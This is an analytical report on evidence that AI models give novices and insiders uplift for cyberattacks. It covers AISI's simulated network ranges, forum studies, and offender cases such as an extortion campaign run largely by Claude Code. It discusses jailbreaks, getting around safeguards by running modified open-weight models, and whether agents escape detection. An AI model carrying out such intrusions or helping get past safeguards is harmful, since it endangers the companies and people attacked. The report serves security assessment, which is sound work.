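Anthropic has published one account of non-experts using a model in this way. Carlini and colleagues write that engineers at the company "with no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for remote code execution vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By morning, the engineers had a complete, working exploit.

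The engineers fully delegated the work to the model, which ran while they slept. They also resemble ordinary engineers more than most of the students and volunteers in other studies do. But they may have known something about security despite lacking formal training, and engineers at an AI company are likely to be unusually good at using its models. They may also have had help from colleagues who had already set up the tools.

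The account is an anecdote without a comparison group. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how many attempts failed or what the same people could have done without the model. There could be many failed attempts, judging by another example in their post. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

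An overnight success is more believable from Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6, given how differently they performed on Firefox. The engineers could also test whether an exploit worked without understanding how the model had found the flaw. Outsiders could estimate a success rate if Anthropic reported how many of its untrained engineers tried and how many succeeded. To measure uplift, Anthropic would also have to give the same task to similar engineers without the model.

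## AI agents tested on simulated and real company networks

RAND's agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, but a company's network is larger than a practice exercise, with many machines and accounts and varying access rights for staff. To test agents on networks more like a company's, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. It has also used agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. No novices took part in these tests, so they can't measure uplift, but their targets are closer to an employer's internal systems than any in the studies with human participants.

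### A 32-step attack on a network without defenders

The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI says its attack chains begin when the attacker first has access to the network. This makes the range more relevant than Meta's practice machines to attacks by insiders, who misuse legitimate access to their employer's systems.

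In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Most of that difference came from the three successful attempts, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their results about 37% of the time. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to finish. Both results suggest an improvement, but ten attempts are too few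 to measure it well.

A small gain at each of 32 steps is enough to double the completion rate. If the steps were equally hard and the agent couldn't recover from a failure, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

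The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for triggering alerts. In a company, an alert at the fifth step might lead someone to suspend the account the agent was using, and the agent would never reach the remaining 27 steps. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

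*AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes tests in which agents sometimes got past the protection on individual machines but left warning signals when they faced defences. Their results varied widely from one run to the next, and they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. The paper dates from June, before the release of the GPT-6 models, so its findings on long chains may already be out of date.

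### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

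The most important change was that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. An agent could succeed only by finding something these specialists had missed.

Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this objective.

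| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which doesn't give the number of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs come from Help Net Security.

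These results are much more consistent than those on The Last Ones. The formula used for RAND's re-run gives a rough lower limit for the true success rate of 78% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and 76% for 11 in 11.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage made the model look faster than it usually was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, for example, reports that it took just over five hours.

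AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It was also surprised by how the agents worked. They formed hypotheses about what they saw, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, where an agent could make a lot of progress by recognising familiar weaknesses.

Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. Irregular found a similar difference between the two generations on real software. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified. A company that found its network safe against Sol could have been badly wrong to assume it was also safe against Astra.

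### What the test conditions mean for an insider

Some of the differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network matter less for an insider than for an outsider, and one makes the test more relevant.

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards in OpenAI's public versions. An employee using a public version would probably encounter refusals, as half of RAND's participants with AI did, and the provider might also notice the activity. The employee could avoid both by running an open-weight model privately and modifying it. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the best closed models.

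The forecast is plausible but uncertain. Open models were about seven months behind on The Last Ones, and UK AISI had warned earlier that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Until open models do, safeguards remain a real obstacle for an employee without special access to a model.

The most serious limitation is the absence of defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre, the team that watches for and investigates suspicious activity. Neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh told organisations not to treat the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

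Here is an illustrative example of how much a response could matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour that it continues. The chance that an attack lasting t hours escapes is:

chance of escape = 0.95^t

The chance of finishing undetected is about 11% for GPT-6 Astra at its median time of 42.6 hours, 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its median of 15.4 hours, and 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models succeeded every time on the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would do much better against this hypothetical team because it is faster. Real detection doesn't happen at a constant hourly rate, because some actions are much more noticeable than others. An agent might also work differently if it had to avoid attention.

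An outside attacker who triggers an alert may lose access and try again later, but an employee who uses their own account or laptop may leave a record that leads directly to them, so one alert could get them fired. But some of what an employee's agent does may look like normal work, at least at first.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well with the software it used to simulate the network. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login details from the rest of the computer. These protections might have blocked or slowed a route that relied on stolen login details, but no run had them on, so it isn't known whether they would have changed the result. They matter more to an insider than to an outsider, because employees already use computers on which colleagues or administrators may have logged in.

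The simulated computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the updates were at least ten weeks old. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but many employers take longer, particularly with systems that only insiders can reach. Newer updates would not have fixed mistakes in how a network is set up or flaws that nobody had reported.

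A mistake in the setup of Zero Energy's router let the agents reach the protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had intended them to break into outer machines first. According to Mathur, AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" and plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

The mistake considerably weakens the result as evidence about outside attackers, because the agents skipped part of the attack, but it matters much less for the question about insiders. An ordinary engineer can usually reach many internal services already and, unlike the agents, also has a working account. In this respect, the mistake made Zero Energy a better test of what an insider's agent could do than AISI had planned.

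AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The agents worked without human guidance, so the results show that an operator wouldn't need to supply hacking expertise during the attack. Someone would still have to get an agent running on the employer's network with the right access, keep it running for many hours, and obtain a model that would carry out the attack. AISI's specialists did all of this before the test began. An engineer could probably learn to set up an agent, but a well-managed company might block unapproved software or connections to outside models.

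The goal was also narrow. An administrator's password gives an attacker a lot of power over a Windows network, but many internal controls don't depend on it. The agents didn't have to get around controls such as requiring a second person to approve a payment or software change. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. Cloud services might have required different methods, while old systems and careless users would probably have made the attack easier.

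The Straits Times quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on the range, because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But 12 out of 12 is not a floor for attacks on real companies, since a security team could stop some of them.

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The evidence supports his claim about UK companies better than it would support one about well-defended companies, because a company with poor security may also have nobody watching for intruders.

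### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI has also tested models on a system that its staff built for real work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform. They used a staging version, a separate copy for testing changes, so they didn't disrupt anyone's work or put real data at risk. The weaknesses they found applied equally to the live platform.

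The exercise assumed an attacker with the access of an ordinary AISI researcher, who would try to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login details. This is very close to the position of an employee trying to get around internal controls, and closer than in Zero Energy, where the agents had no account.

The teams tried three approaches:

- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code for security problems.
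- An autonomous agent explored the staging platform and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

The autonomous agent and the security researcher both found a serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart. In five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the flaw for less than £150, and model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

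The low price makes this attack look easier than it was. AISI's figures cover only the use of the models, not the time staff spent, including on building the autonomous agent's test. The people involved also knew the platform or specialised in cybersecurity, and AISI doesn't say how many took part. Nobody gave an ordinary researcher the same agent or asked similar staff to search without AI.

Once it was running, the autonomous agent found the route without a security expert choosing each step, so an employee with the same access and a similar agent might find such a route too. However, AISI's specialists had designed the task and set the agent's goals.

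Many of the models' other findings were wrong or exaggerated. The source code review produced the most reports of serious flaws and also the most unreliable ones. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than the model claimed, or that an attacker couldn't exploit them. In some cases the team had deliberately accepted the weakness, and in others a different part of the system already prevented the attack. AISI doesn't say how many reports there were or how many were false, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

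Checking these reports required the judgement of AISI's most experienced engineers. The source code review had seemed the easiest approach because it needed little preparation, but it took the most staff time. The teams used a second model to filter some reports, but people still had to compare the results with the code and the running system.

An attacker doesn't have to check every report, because a single real weakness may be enough. Someone without the expertise to judge the reports could simply try them, but failed attempts might attract attention. Suppose a share p of the reports are real, and each attempt at a false one has a chance a of alerting the security team. If there are plenty of reports and successful attempts raise no alert, the chance of finding a real weakness before the first alert is:

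chance of success = p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

In a hypothetical case where one report in ten is real and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of raising an alert, an attacker has about a 53% chance of succeeding before an alert is raised. If an expert can discard enough false reports that half of the rest are real, the chance rises to 91%. Expertise could therefore still matter when a model does the searching, although an agent that can safely test its own findings would reduce that advantage.

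The exercise also gives some evidence about monitoring, because the staging platform had the same detection systems as the live one. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say whether these alerts came before or after the agent reached other users' data, so it's unclear whether a security team acting on them could have stopped the agent in time.

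## Evidence from real offenders who used AI

RAND's trial found signs that AI helped novices with an easy attack. If that effect is real, some trace of it should appear among people who commit crimes. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for one on cybercrime forums and concluded that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled.

### What people said on crime forums

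The researchers searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They found 97,895 discussion threads started between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads probably had little to do with AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and a single matching post brought in the whole thread.

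Hughes and colleagues read 3,203 threads closely. They sampled 600 at random and used a language model to select the other 2,603 as likely discussions of coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant. The random samples were essential because the model's selections alone would have made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was.

Forum members with some coding ability used chatbots to look up errors and write routine code, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. Their success stories mostly came from day jobs and hobbies. Several members explained that you have to know what to ask for and be able to spot which part of the code is wrong when it fails. Beginners at Tang and colleagues' competition struggled with the same things. Low-skilled forum members got more use out of scripts other people had already written than out of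 chatbots.

Sellers also advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly without safety restrictions. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools this way. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that people could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT (getting it to ignore its safety training). After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, so refusals evidently hindered offenders as well as RAND's volunteers.

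AI made more difference to spam, fake social media accounts and romance scams, where offenders need large amounts of plausible text and pictures. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI's biggest effect on cybercrime may come from job losses, if skilled developers who lose their jobs turn to crime. That is speculation, but such a shift would increase the number of capable attackers even if AI gave non-experts no uplift.

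Most of this period predates the agents that solved RAND's challenges. Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. From January 2026, members widely adopted Claude for coding. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and members used agents mainly for dull administrative work and running fake accounts. The update weakens the objection that the study is out of date, although its data end before the release of the models that solved Zero Energy.

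### What the forums could miss

Anyone can join these forums, so the study can't show much about closed groups or people who work alone. Someone who has found a profitable method also has good reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that if AI had given many people new abilities, members would have started selling AI-based tools and services.

That argument works better for tools than for agents. If anyone can pay for a commercial agent and describe the task, sellers may have nothing left to sell. In the same study, when members asked for bots to browse online marketplaces like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market developed.

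The search could also miss a seller who used AI and never mentioned it.

The forums may also be a poor guide to skill barriers elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues point out that technical skill matters little in most cybercrime because offenders can buy or copy what they need. A beginner who already has a working script gains little from a model that writes another. Probably nobody sells a script for attacking a system that one company built for its own staff, so AI could make more difference there.

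### Extortion against 17 organisations

AI companies have records of how people use their models, so they can see some things that forum researchers can't. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an offender who used Claude Code in a data theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The offender threatened to publish the stolen data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more.

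Claude Code did much of the work, including searching for vulnerable targets, helping the offender move through networks, sorting the stolen data and working out from the victims' finances how much to demand. Anthropic reports that it also made tactical and strategic decisions.

This is one of the best-known cases of AI-assisted crime, but it is poor evidence that AI helps novices. Anthropic calls the operation "sophisticated", and the offender had given Claude Code a file of their preferred attack methods, which a beginner would have struggled to write. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, citing the case as an example of one sophisticated person doing what might once have taken a team. Anthropic nevertheless uses the case in its report to argue that AI is lowering the barrier to entry. The case better supports the conclusion that AI lets a capable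 offender attack more victims.

### A ransomware seller with basic coding skills

Another case in the same report is closer to novice uplift. A person in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the report, describes the seller as having "only basic coding skills". The full report adds that the seller appeared unable to build the harder parts or fix problems without Claude.

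Anthropic seems to have judged this mainly from what the seller asked Claude to do. That is useful evidence because people's questions reveal a lot about what they know, but people also delegate work they could do themselves. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write code despite having a strong knowledge of how Windows works. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't show whether someone lacks a skill or is saving time.

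Anthropic's technical analysis found that the ransomware was capable, but the report doesn't give the number of sales or name any victims, so it's unclear whether the seller's customers ever used it successfully. Selling a tool to other criminals is also different from breaking into a company.

Anthropic makes similar claims about North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. It judged from their conversations that they couldn't write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and estimated that about 80% of their Claude use was consistent with having a job. Employers kept paying them, which is some outside evidence of success, but the work was ordinary programming, such as building web pages. The case is relevant to internal security because the workers got inside companies under false identities, though Anthropic doesn't describe them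 using Claude to get around access controls.

### More than 600 firewalls

The most detailed case from 2026 comes from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control traffic into and out of a network, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February.

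AWS's security team rated the attacker's skill as "low-to-medium", based on plans, notes and source code that the attacker had left on a server anyone could read. The attacker could run standard hacking tools, but struggled when a plan from the AI didn't fit what they found. They couldn't fix a failed attack or adapt existing attack code to a new target. These records of failure are better evidence of low skill than a list of chatbot requests, because they show what the attacker couldn't do even with AI.

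The attacker got into the firewalls by trying common passwords on those that were reachable from the internet and lacked multi-factor authentication. This took little skill, but software, much of it written by AI, let the attacker do it on a very large scale. Suppose one firewall in 100 has a weak password. A person who checks 200 by hand finds two, while software that checks 60,000 finds 600, even if the person running it is no more skilled.

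The attack then became more serious in several organisations, where the attacker gained control of the system that manages Windows accounts and copied its whole database of login details. That is a lot for someone of limited skill to achieve, and it is similar to the goal AISI set its agents on Zero Energy. But these targets were much easier. In at least one case, an administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall.

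The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the attacker's notes, targets had installed the relevant security updates or closed off the services the attacker wanted to reach. The attacker usually gave up and looked for an easier victim. This fits the contrast between the easy and hard attack chains in RAND's trial.

An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can fail often and move on to weaker targets. Much of the advantage that AI gave this attacker therefore wouldn't help an employee whose only target is their employer.

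### An insider who asked an AI tool for help

US court records describe an insider who used AI. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, the company fired both brothers on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal conviction. Over the next few hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information.

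The brothers didn't need AI to delete the databases. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company cut off Sohaib's access when it fired him but forgot about Muneeb's. An earlier offence was just as simple. Muneeb wanted the password of someone who had complained to a federal agency, so Sohaib looked it up in a database their employer maintained.

Muneeb allegedly asked AI for help only after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database. According to the indictment, which the Justice Department described in a December 2025 announcement, he asked an AI tool about a minute later how to clear system logs. The announcement doesn't mention the tool's answer or whether he followed its advice. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that he destroyed logs, while the Justice Department refers more generally to the destruction of evidence.

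The attempt to hide the crime still failed. Investigators discovered the question to the AI tool. The Record quotes a passage of the indictment in which the brothers discuss cleaning up before a police search. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026. Muneeb signed a plea deal and later tried to withdraw it.

Sims takes the evidence as a sign that the brothers weren't professional hackers, though they were hardly novices, since both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access computers without authorisation. The case shows that an insider may turn to a chatbot during a crime. It isn't evidence that AI helped him get past a control, because the most important control, removing his access, was never in place.

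### The missing comparisons

These cases have no comparison group, so investigators can only guess what the offenders would have achieved without AI. AWS believes that the firewall attacker would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, which is plausible given how much software the attacker produced. But the attack techniques were well known and many of the tools were free, so the attacker might have broken into some of the firewalls anyway.

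The number of people who tried and failed is also missing. Suppose investigators hear of ten low-skilled offenders who used AI to break into companies in a year. The success rate would be one in ten if 100 such people had tried and one in 10,000 if 100,000 had tried, but the ten published cases would look the same. At the higher rate, any company that learned of an attempt should be very worried. AWS's account is unusual in describing failures, but it doesn't give how many firewalls the attacker tried or how many networks they got no further in.

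Known offenders may also differ from the rest. People who leave their plans on a public server are easier to study than careful ones, and they may be less skilled, so published cases could overstate how many AI-assisted attackers are beginners. On the other hand, a beginner who steals something and is never caught doesn't appear in those cases. Anthropic can detect only people who use its own models, which excludes anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

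Companies also choose which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. AWS's post ends by recommending several of its own security products, and Anthropic sells the model that its report portrays as very capable. The accounts may still be accurate, and Anthropic's report also embarrasses the company.

AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers by reporting how many of the accounts they ban for hacking seem to belong to beginners, how far those people got, and how many gave up after a refusal or a failed attempt. Researchers could also follow forum members who were posting before ChatGPT came out and compare what they produced before and after they started using AI. This would compare offenders with themselves, but it wouldn't isolate AI's effect, because people also gain experience over time.

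## Where the studies agree and why they differ

The main studies tested different people, models and tasks, and only some had a comparison group without AI.

| Study | Participants | Models | Form of AI | Compared with | Task | Result for non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 technical participants, 31 experts | Llama 3 405B (2024) | Chatbot | Same people without AI | Easy practice machines | 22% more phases, not significant; nobody finished |
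| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | GPT-4o and similar (2024) | Chatbot built into a decompiler | Same people without AI | Understanding two programs | About twice the understanding rate |
| *Script Kiddie Uplift* | 38 novices | 2025 and earlier | Code written by a model | Attempts without the code | Eight simple tasks | Nearly one step further |
| Schachner and Wachter | One IT worker | Claude (2024–25) | Agent | Survey of 29 people | Five challenges | Solved four |
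| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | Teams' own choice (2025) | Supervised agents | Teams that chose not to use AI | 36 challenges | 73% of all AI teams solved at least one, against 46% |
| Xi and colleagues | 95 teams | Various (2025) | Chatbots and agents | No group without AI | 16 challenges in the main event | Uplift not measured |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others (2025) | Chatbot | Randomised group without AI | Three attack chains | Novices up 18 points on the easiest; nearly all failed the others |
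| Kearns and colleagues | First-time competitors | Unknown (up to 2026) | Unknown | Beginners in earlier years | Hard challenges | Nearly half solved one, against 20–26% |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 players, mostly students | Claude models | Chatbot | Agents alone | 17 challenges | Agents beat most players |
| Sperisen and colleagues | None | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (2026) | Agent | People in RAND's trial | RAND's challenges | No novices; agent solved all |
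| AISI | None | Mythos Preview, GPT-6.2 Astra and others (2026) | Agent | No human group | Simulated company networks | No novices; best agents finished |

### What the studies have in common

Four of these studies compared the gains of more and less skilled people, and all four found a larger gain for the less skilled on their main measure. This would happen about one time in 16 if each study were equally likely to favour either group, but the odds slightly favoured the less skilled because skilled people have less room to improve. The differences at Meta and RAND could also be due to chance, and the NeuroGrid speed figures that Mitchell reports show a bigger advantage for elite teams. Overall, non-experts seem to gain more, though not necessarily enough to catch up.

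The gains from chatbots are clearest on early or easy steps, such as the first questions in RAND's attack chains and the standard algorithms in Basque and colleagues' programs. NeuroGrid is a partial exception, since the AI teams' advantage, measured as a ratio, was largest on medium-difficulty challenges. Those teams had agents, which can explain the first step of an attack and also carry out the middle ones.

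No trial has shown most novices completing a hard attack with a chatbot from 2025 or earlier. Agents from 2026 have completed much harder ones by themselves. This gap has four likely explanations, which overlap.

### Older models

The weak result in Meta's study is probably mostly due to the age of the model it tested, Llama 3 405B. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Llama 3 405B dates from about that time, so it probably lacked the skills to give participants much help.

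It is harder to say how much model age explains in the RAND trial, where the newest models were only about six months older than Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 2.4 times over those six months. That figure replaced an earlier estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security. At the earlier rate, growth would be only 1.7 times (2^(6/8)).

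Growth of that size could turn near-total failure into complete success only if RAND's harder challenges were just slightly too difficult for the older models. This is possible, since Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models can now solve some of the company's private challenges that they previously couldn't solve under its test conditions.

Model age can't be the whole explanation, because agents in Tang and colleagues' competition beat most of the players, who could also use Claude models. The missing tests are of the 2025 models working as agents on RAND's challenges, and of novices using 2026 models as chatbots.

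### People using good advice badly

A biology study provides the best evidence for this explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on difficult questions and computer-based tasks, some with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

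Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Novices can lower the score by overruling correct answers. For example, if a model is right half the time and a novice replaces a random third of its answers with their own, which are right 5% of the time, accuracy falls from 50% to 35% (⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 5%).

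This comparison is somewhat unfair to the novices, because the model that beat them was often the best one, and a novice can't know in advance which model that will be. People also did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues think this shows the value of working with a model on open-ended questions, but a few participants had found questions from the test online, which may explain some of the advantage.

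Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the hacking competition, players rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's commands and many still did badly, which seems to conflict with this. The two findings are compatible if deference helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. Using a model well would then require knowing when to doubt it, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

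A trial could test this explanation by giving half of its AI group thorough training in using models. It should also report how the same models score alone on the same tasks. RAND's summary doesn't include this score for the 2025 models, so it's unclear how much of the models' ability the participants failed to use.

### Models giving wrong advice

In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of practical tasks. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). These results at first seemed to show the limits of advice in general.

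With so few successes, the trial can't measure the size of the effect precisely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes would have raised the AI group's rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

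As in RAND's trial, the AI group made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an early lead carries through to later steps. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

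One task required participants to choose DNA fragments from a list and then assemble them in the laboratory. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most people failed at the practical work.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a different count based on the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong fragments and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

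The practical work was therefore probably less of a barrier than it had seemed. The 41% comes from only 29 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. People who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with the right materials.

These mistakes often came from the models, and the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than the 2026 models did. This makes it hard to separate wrong advice from poor use of a model, because the same vague question might get a wrong answer from an older model and a right one from a newer one. Participants had four hours of training in using models before the trial. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this.

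Wrong advice has also misled people in security studies, including the three participants in Basque and colleagues' study who described a flaw that didn't exist. But a mistake is usually less of a setback in hacking than in biology. A faulty command often fails within seconds, which gives an agent a chance to recover, while a laboratory error may take days to show up.

RAND's summary doesn't report how often the chatbots gave participants wrong advice. Checking the conversations as Rodriguez and colleagues did would help, but it is slow. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as an unsolved problem for such trials. A more direct test would have experts correct the model's answers for a random half of the participants. If those participants did much better than the rest, wrong advice would be an important cause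 of failure.

### Refusals

Refusals probably explain the least. In the laboratory trial, the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were turned off, but participants with AI still didn't complete the core tasks more often than those without it. Meta's participants also had an unmoderated model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the safeguards were on, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, but refusals are unlikely to be the main reason participants with AI did worse than the models alone.

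Hacking could be different, because half of the RAND participants who had AI met at least one refusal. Beginners may also get more refusals because of how they ask. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab, which published Hamin and Scott's experiment, reports that safeguards seemed to make models less useful to novices who wanted high-level instructions for a hacking task. Someone with more skill can ask for one piece of code at a time, which often looks the same as a harmless request.

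Safeguards may explain some of the difference between RAND's trial and AISI's test on Zero Energy, in which the models had no cyber safeguards. They explain less of the difference between the trial and RAND's own re-run, in which Sperisen and colleagues used publicly available models and still solved everything. A randomised trial of one model with and without its safeguards is still missing.

Of the four explanations, the best supported are that the models were older and that they gave wrong advice, and these two partly overlap. There is also good evidence, at least in biology, that novices used the models poorly. An agent reduces that problem because it acts on the model's decisions directly, without a novice choosing which ones to follow.

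### Estimating uplift without a trial

Many questions about uplift will never be tested in a trial, partly because nobody can run a trial on a model that doesn't exist yet. Trials can also be slow and expensive. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and, according to METR, cost $1.9 million. METR argues that the cost is less of an obstacle than people assume, since LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing models, cost $2.9 million.

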